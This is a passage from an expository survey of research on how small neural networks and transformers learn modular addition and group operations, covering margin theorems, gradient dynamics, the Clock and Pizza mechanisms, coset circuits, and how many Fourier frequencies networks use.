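- a particular measure of total weight, which cubes the length of each neuron's list of weights before adding them up. (Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by 2³.)

In any network with the largest possible margin, each neuron then has exactly one frequency, and its phases add up as in Gromov's design. Every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

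The reason for a single frequency is easy to see in the proof. A neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w adds to the average margin an amount proportional to

Σₖ û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k), over all k ≠ 0.

Each term is a product of three amplitudes, but the budget limits the sum of their squares. If a neuron divides its budget equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2, so the two products add up to 71% of what one frequency would give. For an equal split among m frequencies, the fraction is 1/√m. When p = 71, the memorising network spreads its weight over all 35 frequencies, and its margin is about a sixth of the best one.

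To connect this with training, Morwani and colleagues use an earlier theorem about networks trained with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best network under that objective approaches the maximum. Gradient descent might never find that network, so they tested this by training 500 neurons on addition modulo 71. They raised the learning rate from 0.05 to 51.2 during training because progress becomes so slow near the end. The margin approached the predicted value, and nearly all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. The single-frequency theorem doesn't cover networks with ReLU and an ordinary penalty, but those roughly matched it, with around 90% of each neuron's power at one frequency.

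Both of these networks used every frequency, as predicted. The prediction fails for the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained, which used only a handful of the 56 frequencies. Margin maximisation is therefore a better guide to what one neuron does than to which frequencies a whole network uses.

A second theorem in the paper extends the result to groups whose irreps are all real, provided that a certain weighted sum of characters is negative for every element except the identity. The condition holds for the groups of permutations of up to five objects. Without that condition, each neuron still has a single irrep, but some irreps may be missing from the network.

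Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the clock theorem to sums of k numbers. The conclusion is the same, but the network has to raise its input to the power k instead of squaring it. The proof requires 2²ᵏ⁻²(p − 1) neurons, four times as many for each additional number, which comes to 2,944 for four numbers modulo 47. They trained a network of this size on half of the 4.9 million possible sums. After training, each neuron had one frequency, and all frequencies were present. This matched the theorem, though they had chosen the non-linear step to suit the number of inputs.

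### Following the gradient

Margin theorems describe the best end point and say little about the route. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, start from the training data. They ask how likely each combination of second number and answer is, given the first number. For the full addition table, these probabilities form a shift matrix divided by p. If all the weights are small at first, this matrix controls the main part of the gradient, and so the Fourier basis comes out of the data before anyone has looked at a trained network. The equations then separate by frequency. For frequency k,

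rate of change of û(k) ≈ C · ŵ(k) · v̂(k)* − δ · û(k),

where C is a positive constant, the star is the complex conjugate, and δ is the strength of weight decay. Similar equations hold for v̂ and ŵ. The first term is again a product, so a frequency with a head start grows faster and faster, while weight decay wears away neurons that don't get going in time.

In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the weight decay δ, even though the symmetry of addition was the same each time. They trained networks on 80% of an addition table, with a tenth of the training answers random. Without weight decay, the network learned all its training examples, including the false ones, and got none of the test sums right. With δ = 0.0005 it generalised and didn't fit the false answers, but with δ = 0.001 training didn't converge. When the network did generalise, most neurons shrank to nothing and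 the few that grew had concentrated spectra.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to XOR, which compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. Like addition, XOR is a group operation, and they report that the frequency they had predicted appeared in training. This is closer to a real forecast than most of the work on addition, although XOR's Fourier transform is also well known.

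The most general proof, by He and colleagues, covers every finite group. Their two-layer network uses squaring and trains on the full table. Each neuron has three weight vectors, one for each input and one for the output, and training keeps every vector at length 1. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It shows that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron ends up with a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, since the weights are real).

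For irreps of more than one dimension, the Fourier coefficients are matrices. The theorem shows that the surviving matrices have rank one, which means that each is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. A 4 × 4 matrix has 16 free parameters, but only 7 if its rank is one. Clock addition could not have shown this rank-one structure because its coefficients are single numbers. The three matrices are also aligned, meaning that the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. On a clock, this alignment reduces to Gromov's rule about phases.

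### Climbing an energy landscape

The proof treats each neuron as a climber. While the network's scores are close to zero, the loss is a constant minus a sum of terms, one for each neuron. A neuron's term is proportional to

Ω = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr(ŵ(ρ)* v̂(ρ) û(ρ)),

where the sum runs over all irreps except the trivial one and the star now stands for the conjugate transpose. On a clock this is the sum of triple products from the margin proof. He and colleagues call Ω an energy, and lowering the loss means raising it. Since the three lists of weights have fixed length, the neuron moves over a closed surface (the product of three spheres) and can't climb for ever.

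The climb can stop only where the slope is zero. He and colleagues list all such points and rule out most of them in two ways. The climb can reach points with negative energy, and the most degenerate points with zero energy, only if the three lists start with exactly equal strength in every irrep. Random weights meet this condition with probability zero.

Most of the other stopping points are saddles, like mountain passes, where the ground is level but a climber who turns aside can still go up. Some uphill paths end exactly at a pass, but on a map their starting points form a line with no area. He and colleagues prove the equivalent for their surface, so a random start has zero probability of leading to a saddle. The only stopping points left have positive energy, one irrep and rank one. Which irrep a neuron ends up with depends on its starting weights.

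An experiment tested the result on a non-commutative group with 21 elements, chosen because some of its irreps are three-dimensional and some differ from their own conjugates. Each of the 20 strongest neurons had one irrep and its conjugate, the matrices approached rank one, and the network reached perfect accuracy.

For commutative groups whose only self-conjugate irrep is the trivial one, they also prove that a wide enough network gets every answer right, even when both inputs share the same weights. Sharing weights makes φ equal to ψ in Gromov's formula, so the phases also drop out of the terms that peak at c = 2a and c = 2b. On a 13-hour clock, for example, the network that adds 9 and 7 gives its highest score to the correct answer, 3, but also raises the scores of 5 (9 + 9) and 1 (7 + 7), each by half as much.

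### Too few examples

These proofs can't explain grokking because they cover networks trained on the full table, which leaves no new sums to generalise to. He and colleagues name the split between training and test data as an open problem. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) addresses part of it.

In Tian's account, the output layer first memorises the training examples using random hidden features. A useful signal reaches the hidden neurons only after this. Each neuron then starts to climb its own energy function, which measures how well the neuron's output predicts the answer. For networks with a squaring activation trained on the full table, Tian proves that every local maximum of this energy is a single irrep (or a conjugate pair).

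The peaks survive when some of the table is missing. For a group with M elements and an irrep of dimension d, a random sample of about d²M log M examples is enough, up to a constant. The full table has M² entries, so the share needed falls as the group grows, roughly as (log M)/M. Experiments with modular addition followed this curve closely. The bound suggests that irreps of higher dimension need more examples, with a four-dimensional irrep needing 16 times as many as a one-dimensional one.

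With too little data, the peaks can be different. Tian proves that when all the examples have the same answer, the only peaks are memorising solutions. Near the boundary between too little and enough data, memorising and Fourier solutions can both be peaks, and the training settings affect which one the network reaches. In training on a fifth of the table modulo 127, small learning rates led to Fourier features, while a learning rate of 0.005 led to memorisation, which had the higher energy. So the fourth premise does not hold for training in general, but it does hold when the examples cover enough of the table and the optimiser stays near the right peak.

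### How much the idealisations matter

Squaring makes the algebra easy, but few practical networks use it. He et al. cite an earlier paper by four of the five, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which found similar features with ReLU. They say the quadratic part of the non-linear step is what matters.

However, the theorem does not hold for every individual ReLU neuron. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) considers one ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay. At the start, the neuron responds to only one pair, (0, 0), and its output weights push the score for that pair the wrong way. Training reduces the response to zero, after which the neuron is inactive for all inputs and its weights never change. Apart from a constant, these final weights are spikes at 0, with equal power at every frequency.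 Nearby starting points lead to much the same result, so the failure has nonzero probability. An appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol describes a second neuron that stays active forever and memorises one entry of the table.

This refutes the claim that training *always* drives a ReLU neuron to one frequency, but it is weak evidence about how often training fails. In Memana's example, all but one of the p² pairs must start below the neuron's threshold, which is extremely unlikely when p is large. A single neuron can't solve the task, and a network with hundreds of neurons can still work if some of them fail. Memana notes that the question is still open for non-linear functions that never switch off completely.

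The proof by He and colleagues has another gap. It replaces the true loss with an approximation that is accurate while the scores are small. For any fixed length of training, the two losses stay close if the scores start small enough, but the theorem describes endless training under the approximate loss. The network then needs a second stage to reach high confidence, with the directions of the weights frozen and only their scale growing, but ordinary training doesn't separate these stages.

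Experiments suggest that the result holds beyond the cases the proofs cover. Transformers, which have attention and more layers, still learn waves for this task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used a different learning rule for training on addition modulo 31 and again found networks that relied on a small set of input frequencies. The proofs explain the result through a product of three amplitudes, and that explanation doesn't obviously depend on the details they leave out.

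### Sums that never wrap round

If the clock's symmetry pushes networks towards waves, removing the symmetry should remove that push. One task without this symmetry is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 11, with answers from 0 to 22. These numbers are not a group under ordinary addition, because 5 has no inverse among them.

Waves still work, for example those of a 23-hour clock, on which these sums never wrap round. But representing numbers by size is now possible too, and it is easier. Let the score of answer c be −(c − a − b)², which is highest when c = a + b. Multiplied out, this is

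2c(a + b) − c² − (a + b)².

The last term is the same for every c, so it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. The remaining terms contain no product of a and b, so a linear network with a constant for each answer can compute them, though such a network cannot compute clock addition.

When adding on a 12-hour clock, 12 pairs of numbers give each answer, and each number comes first in exactly one of those pairs. Tian points out that the average input is therefore the same for every answer, so a linear method has nothing to learn from. In ordinary addition, by contrast, the pairs that sum to s have an average first number of s/2, so a large first number is evidence of a large answer.

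This also breaks a condition in Wang and colleagues' analysis, which assumes that the first number alone gives no information about the answer. Under that assumption, the largest term in the gradient cancels, leaving the products that favour waves. For ordinary addition, that term doesn't cancel, at least if the non-linear step has a linear part, and with small starting weights it should dominate early training. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect waves here, which fits a reader's guess in the LessWrong discussion.

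### Formulas that are not groups

The formula a² + b² modulo p lacks a group structure in another way. Its table has identical rows for 1 and p − 1, which never happens in a group. But one-hot inputs let the network store any function of a, including cos(wa²). The squares are still added modulo p, which preserves some of the symmetry, so Gromov's construction works as before with a² and b² in place of a and b. The output weights would be ordinary waves, and the input weights would look irregular unless plotted against the squares.

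A formula that mixes its inputs more thoroughly, such as a³ + ab², can't be rewritten in the same way, or at least not in any obvious way. From the symmetry argument, we would expect networks to struggle to learn it, and the networks of Power and colleagues did fail on a cubic formula. But a failed training run is weak evidence, since a longer run or different settings might have succeeded.

Their rule that switches between division and subtraction is a bigger problem for the argument. Dividing by 3 and then subtracting 2 gives a different result from subtracting 2 and then dividing by 3, so the matrices for the two kinds of step don't commute, and no single basis makes them all diagonal. The networks still learned the rule, so they can evidently generalise without a shared Fourier basis, although such a basis may explain how they generalise on a clock.

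## One basis, several mechanisms

Two networks can represent numbers with the same waves but add the numbers differently. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed multiplies waves, following the angle-addition identities. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this method the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza, which starts from the same waves but doesn't need multiplication.

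They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, like Nanda and colleagues' network. Others had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. This removes the easiest place for a network to multiply. They examined one network of each kind most closely, and both arranged the numbers in circles.

### Adding the angles or averaging the points

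Both methods start by storing each number as a point on a circle, with w = 2πk/n as before. The Clock then finds the point at the sum of the two angles:

(cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))).

The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the total angle, or in the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer in both cases, because opposite directions differ by half a turn, which doubles to a full turn. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The region closer to one of these lines than to any other looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

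A network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the earlier example of 9 + 7 on the 13-hour clock, with k = 1, the two points are (−0.355, −0.935) and (−0.971, −0.239), and their midpoint is (−0.663, −0.587). The first coordinate of the doubled point is roughly 0.663 − 0.587 = 0.076. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.830 for the second. The point (0.076, 0.830) is at 84.8 degrees, and the nearest hour is 3, the correct answer, at 83.1 degrees.

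The Pizza's score for answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Seven pairs add up to 3 on the 13-hour clock, ignoring order, and the two methods give the right answer these scores:

| Pair | 8 + 8 | 1 + 2 | 9 + 7 | 0 + 3 | 10 + 6 | 12 + 4 | 11 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
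| **Clock** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Pizza** | 1 | 0.971 | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.568 | 0.355 | 0.121 |

The Pizza is weakest when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, and it fails completely when they are exactly opposite. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

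### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. One, *distance irrelevance*, is the spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on a − b, as in the Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how a small change to a's embedding affects a score with how a small change to b's embedding affects it. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the two effects are the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4% for constant attention and 33.4% for ordinary attention.

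The researchers also cut the constant-attention network down to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained just over 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With a single circle the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right.

To see what decides between the methods, they added a setting α, the attention rate, which mixes the two kinds of attention:

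α × (ordinary attention) + (1 − α) × (constant attention).

Networks with circular embeddings learned the Pizza at low α and the Clock at high α, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. They also suggest that some networks near the boundary use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. The group, the task and the waves were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the change of mechanism.

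This comparison leaves out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, and for two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or looping curves, which the researchers left for later work. The test was strict, requiring the four main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves on average. A network that mixed two frequencies in one direction could fail it and still use few frequencies overall. These failures are therefore weak evidence against the Fourier basis, but they limit how much the choice between Clock and Pizza can explain.

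### Discs, circles and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer run the same algorithm after all. They trained networks of four designs on addition modulo 59 (703 of each, according to the appendix). Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The third had no attention and added the two embeddings, and the fourth placed them side by side, so that the hidden neurons could weight them separately.

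Their argument starts with single neurons. Before its non-linear step, a first-layer neuron in these networks computes something close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

as in Gromov's construction. Now take all the neurons with one frequency and treat their values for a pair (a, b) as the coordinates of a point. The 3,481 possible pairs then trace out a shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how the phases φ and ψ are distributed, only two shapes are possible. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the points form a disc, which is the set of midpoints in the Pizza. If the two phases vary independently, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's representation would be a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at a single point, and the theorem rules this out for the first layer.

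Topologists tell such shapes apart by counting holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. The networks that received the embeddings side by side mostly formed tori in the first layer. The other three designs, including the transformers with ordinary attention, mostly formed discs. Zhong and colleagues had published one of these networks as an example of the Clock. Two coordinates captured over 99% of the variation in its neurons at one frequency, and the points lay in a disc. Circles appeared only in deeper layers and in the scores.

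This is good evidence that the published "Clock" network doesn't finish the Clock's calculation in its attention layer. The claim that both kinds of transformer run the same algorithm is harder to fully accept. Their distributions of phases were close (0.034 apart on a standard measure, compared with at least 0.17 between either of them and the side-by-side design), but the difference was statistically significant. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two older measures, gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of transformer fairly well, though not in every case. They also found neurons in the ordinary-attention networks with an extra term in a + b, which requires multiplication. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity. Both kinds of transformer seem to mostly run the Pizza, and those with ordinary attention seem to add some of the Clock.

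### Permutations: multiplying matrices or sorting by coset

For permutations of five objects, the disagreement was about whether networks multiply anything at all. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a method with three steps. For inputs x and y, the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of an irrep. It multiplies them to get ρ(xy). Then it gives each candidate z the score

tr(ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)),

which is a character, so it peaks at z = xy. On a clock, this is twice the Clock's score, so the Clock is a special case.

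Their main network had 128 hidden neurons. Its input weights lay almost entirely in two irreps: the sign irrep, which is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and the four-dimensional standard irrep. The standard irrep accounted for 119 neurons and the sign irrep for seven, while the other two neurons were never active. The characters of these two irreps explained 85% of the variation in the scores. The researchers could also reconstruct ρ(xy) almost exactly from the neurons' outputs. Removing the standard irrep's part of ρ(xy) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

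Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks with the same set-up, and another 100 on permutations of six objects. They found that each input's contribution to a neuron, measured before the ReLU, took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. More than 99% of the neurons showed this pattern to some degree, and most of them almost perfectly.

One of their examples shows how such a neuron works. Suppose the permutation applied first moves the contents of place 5 to place i, and the one applied second moves the contents of place j to place 1. Together they move the contents of place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the value of i from the value of j. The result is zero exactly when i = j, so the neuron compares i and j without multiplication.

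A ReLU discards negative results, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those. If either neuron is active, the combined permutation doesn't take place 5 to place 1, and the output weights favour the answers that don't either. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a finishing place, and together they rule out every answer but one.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign irrep, where each matrix is a single number. They also tested their account by changing the trained networks. Removing the neurons that didn't follow cosets did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 networks. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which should make each neuron a better detector, cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

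Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then repeated several of these changes, including the absolute value, on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group has only trivial subgroups, so a network can't add by sorting numbers into exact cosets. Every change still moved the results in the same direction as before, and the absolute value again lowered the loss, from 0.071 to 0.0045. These tests could have counted against the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly.

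### How the same weights can show both patterns

A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones. The entry in row 1 and column 5 is 1 if the permutation takes the contents of place 5 to place 1. The permutations that do this form a coset, so each of the 25 entries records whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset.

This matrix splits into the trivial irrep and the standard irrep. If a neuron's weights are constant on cosets of this kind, subtracting their average leaves Fourier coefficients only in the standard irrep. The same weights therefore appear as an irrep after a Fourier transform and as a few constant values when sorted by coset. This also helps explain how Chughtai and colleagues could reconstruct ρ(xy) from the neurons' outputs, since a set of neurons that detects these cosets already contains the entries of the matrix.

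The two patterns don't always occur together. The 12 permutations that rearrange places 1 to 3 among themselves and places 4 and 5 among themselves form a subgroup whose indicator function splits its Fourier weight between two irreps (56% and 44%, excluding the trivial irrep). Conversely, the character of the standard irrep uses only one irrep, but it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than the identity, because it peaks only at the identity.

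Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in their networks had both properties, and proved that the weights must then have the form v·ρ(g)q, where v is a fixed vector and q belongs to a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices ρ(g) permute. For permutations of four objects, one ρ-set consists of the four corners of a tetrahedron, since every permutation moves corners to corners. For five objects, the smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep has five equally spaced vectors in four dimensions. Marchetti and colleagues credit this work with unifying the two accounts.

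The joint account also describes how the neurons work together, which neither of the earlier ones did precisely. For the standard irrep, there is one neuron (or one group of neurons) for each ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set, 25 in all, and they all use the same v. For a candidate z, let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Let vᵢ be the value that v gives to place i. Adding up the 25 neurons gives z, apart from constants, the score

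−Σᵢ max(0, v_g(i) − vᵢ),

where g(i) is the place to which g moves the contents of place i. The right answer has a score of 0, and if the five values are all different, every other candidate has a negative score. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a candidate whose g swaps places 1 and 2 scores −2, and one whose g swaps places 1 and 5 scores −8.

A researcher could distinguish this from the matrix account by the scores alone. The character of the standard irrep is the number of places that g leaves unchanged, minus 1. Both swaps leave three places unchanged, so they would get the same score under the matrix account. The difference may be part of why characters left 15% of the variation unexplained in Chughtai and colleagues' main network.

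The joint account may also explain why networks learn some irreps more often than others. Over 50 runs, the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard irrep much more often than the standard irrep multiplied by the sign. Chughtai and colleagues had expected equal frequencies because both irreps are four-dimensional. But the smallest ρ-set for the sign-multiplied irrep has ten vectors, so its circuit needs at least 100 neurons. This explanation came after the result, and it ranks the irreps by likelihood without giving probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still lists the distribution of learned irreps as an open problem.

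### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues also wanted a stricter test than removing parts of a network and measuring the loss. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than trying every input, which for permutations of five objects means 14,400 pairs.

If a network matched the ρ-set formula exactly, its score for z would depend only on g. The margin would then be the same for every pair of inputs, and a single run would be enough to find it. Real networks deviate a little. So the researchers' program

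1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly,
2. finds its margin,
3. calculates, for each pair of inputs, a limit on how far the real scores can differ from the ideal ones, and
4. counts the pairs for which this limit is smaller than the margin.

The real network must be right about all of those pairs, so their share is a proved lower bound on its accuracy.

They applied this to 100 networks. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. Few of the bounds were near this average, however. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half.

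Many of the failures had one or both of two visible causes. In some networks, v differed from neuron to neuron, which breaks the step that makes the score depend only on g. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have left them at a poor local minimum. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that those networks approximate the full sum using only part of it. One or both of these problems affected 45 networks, and the average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

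A program based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network. This doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to make choices when turning an informal explanation into a program, and they admit that theirs may have been too pessimistic. But the result fits a gap in the account, which requires the sum inside a neuron to be zero for one coset but doesn't specify how far from zero it must be for the others. If the sum were barely above zero for many pairs, the network could sort permutations by coset and still get answers wrong.

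The older descriptions, in terms of irreps and cosets, fitted all 100 networks but led to no useful guarantees for any of them. The more detailed description fitted about half of the networks and led to substantial guarantees for those.

### When do two networks run the same algorithm?

Whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. All accurate networks run the same algorithm if the description includes only inputs and outputs, but hardly any two do if it includes every weight. The disputes over the Clock and the Pizza, and over matrices and cosets, are about levels of detail between these extremes.

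Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose one such level. Their hypothesis is that all four designs approximate a single map from the torus to the circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

If the four inputs are cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), these are the angle-addition identities, so the map is clock addition at one frequency. Any network that starts with points on a circle and ends with the right answer on a circle must approximate this map somehow. So saying that two networks share it adds very little to saying that both use waves and are accurate. Describing a network as multiplying representation matrices has the same problem if the description covers only the overall result, because ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy) is part of the definition of a representation.

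One test of a coarse description is whether it excludes any network that gets every answer right. The prediction that each neuron has a single frequency or irrep passes this test. Morwani and colleagues wrote down a memorising network that adds perfectly but whose neurons use every frequency equally. Trained networks could have resembled it, but in these studies they mostly didn't. The theorem about discs and tori also passes, because a circle in the first layer would have contradicted it.

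However, the group doesn't determine which of the two shapes appears. The networks that received the embeddings side by side learned tori from the same sums, even though a + b = b + a might lead one to expect a disc, with every neuron treating its two inputs alike (φ = ψ). The task's symmetry was enough to predict the waves, but predicting the mechanism also required knowing how the network was built.

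The finer distinctions matter most when a network makes errors. A Clock and a Pizza network with perfect accuracy give the same answers to all 3,481 sums. Removing some of their circles makes the Pizza network fail first on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the remaining circles, while the Clock network's errors don't depend on the difference between the inputs. *Math for AI safety* argues more generally that two networks with equally low loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and that the algorithm determines how. The Clock and the Pizza both add angles, but they are different algorithms for someone who needs to know which inputs will cause errors.

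McCracken and colleagues offer another unified description of these networks, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. It includes a claim about how many frequencies a network needs, which is easier to disprove than a claim that two methods are really the same.

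## How many components a network uses, and which ones

With frequency 1 alone on the 13-hour clock, the right answer to 9 + 7 beats its neighbours by a margin of only 0.115. The neighbours score well because one hour is a small turn. At frequency 5, each hour turns the pointer five times as far, so neighbouring numbers end up far apart. Adding the scores at the two frequencies gives:

| Candidate answer | 3 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 0 and 6 | 12 and 7 | 11 and 8 | 10 and 9 |
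|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency 1** | 1 | 0.885 | 0.568 | 0.121 | −0.355 | −0.749 | −0.971 |
| **Frequency 5** | 1 | −0.749 | 0.121 | 0.568 | −0.971 | 0.885 | −0.355 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.33 | 0.14 | −1.33 |

The best wrong answers now score 0.69, so the margin is about 1.31. Doubling the number of frequencies has made the margin more than 11 times as large.

### The margin as a distance

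The two frequencies store each number as four coordinates, a cosine and a sine for each. This list is the number's codeword. If m frequencies have equal weight, the squared distance between the codewords of g and h is

2m − 2 Σₖ cos(2πk(g − h)/13),

where the sum runs over the frequencies in use. This is twice the amount by which h loses when g is the right answer. The margin is therefore half the smallest squared distance between any two codewords. With frequency 1 alone, the closest codewords are 0.48 apart, and with frequencies 1 and 5 they are 1.62 apart. Noise has to move a codeword at least half that distance before another number becomes the best match.

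The best partner for frequency 1 is frequency 5. Pairing 1 with 3 or 4 instead lowers the margin to 0.99, and pairing it with 2 or 6 lowers it to 0.55. With all six frequencies, the right answer scores 6 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, so all 13 codewords are equally far apart. The margin per frequency is then 1.08, the highest possible, because the 13 scores at each frequency sum to zero.

The same calculation works for the five frequencies in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, which adds on a 113-hour clock. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 hours away on either side, score 2.59. The margin is 2.41, more than a thousand times the margin from any single frequency.

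### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues describe this as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem doesn't help on a clock with a prime number of hours, but a wave still groups numbers together. On the 13-hour clock, 5 × 8 = 40, which wraps to 1, so a step of 8 hours moves the frequency-5 pointer by a thirteenth of a turn. The numbers closest to 3 are therefore 11 and 8 (one step of 8 in either direction), followed by 6 and 0. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers linked by such steps an approximate coset.

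Taking up to two steps either way from 3 gives the set {0, 8, 3, 11, 6} at frequency 5 and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at frequency 1. Only 3 is in both sets. A network can add up scores that fall gradually with distance, so it doesn't need sharp boundaries like these.

Exact cosets are a special case. On a 66-hour clock, a neuron at frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. On a 67-hour clock, a neuron at the same frequency responds slightly differently to every number.

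Before arriving at the approximate version, McCracken and colleagues expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem. Early results showed a preference for frequencies that divide the modulus. But the networks often had only one such frequency, along with others that matched no exact coset, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike.

Their theorem that first-layer neurons fire only on approximate cosets adds little to the finding that the neurons compute waves. The definition of an approximate coset allows a run of any length, and according to the proof, every sinusoidal neuron meets the condition. Their claim about the number of frequencies is more useful because a test could show it to be wrong.

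### How many frequencies are enough?

Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random on an n-hour clock and gives them equal weight. We want every wrong answer to trail the right one by more than a fraction δ of the top score, with probability at least ρ. McCracken and colleagues find that this holds if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

A wrong answer that is d hours away gets a score close to m only if every product fd/n is close to a whole number, where f is each of the frequencies in turn. The m products, ignoring their whole parts, are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional cube. The margin is too small only if this point is inside a small ball around a corner of the cube, where all the coordinates are whole numbers. The ball's volume shrinks exponentially as m grows. There are about n/2 distances d to check, because d hours forward and d hours back give the same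 score. The total risk is therefore at most about

(n/2) · (eδ/π)^(m/2).

Requiring this to be less than 1 − ρ gives the bound. Coding theorists use similar counting arguments to show that a randomly chosen code is usually good.

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.455 + 3.219 = 12.674 and the denominator is 2.447, so m must exceed 5.18 and six frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five, and their four other networks used three or four. These smaller numbers are consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of random frequencies, not a minimum.

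The agreement is less impressive because δ and ρ are free choices. With δ = 0.1 and only an even chance of success, the calculation gives four frequencies. With ρ = 0.9 and a required margin of half the top score, it gives 16. McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values describe real networks, and they call the calculation a heuristic. It replaces cosines with an approximation that is inaccurate far from whole numbers.

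With δ and ρ fixed, the bound on the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus n, or O(log n). Increasing the modulus from 59 to 4,999 adds fewer than four frequencies. The number of remainders used in the exact Chinese remainder theorem also grows at most logarithmically, since n has at most log₂ n prime factors.

### What trained networks do

McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in networks without attention for moduli from 3 to 4,999. They did the same for moduli up to 4,013 in transformers with constant attention (the design behind the Pizza) and ordinary attention (the design behind the Clock). The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely for all three designs. Networks with a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the training settings that worked.

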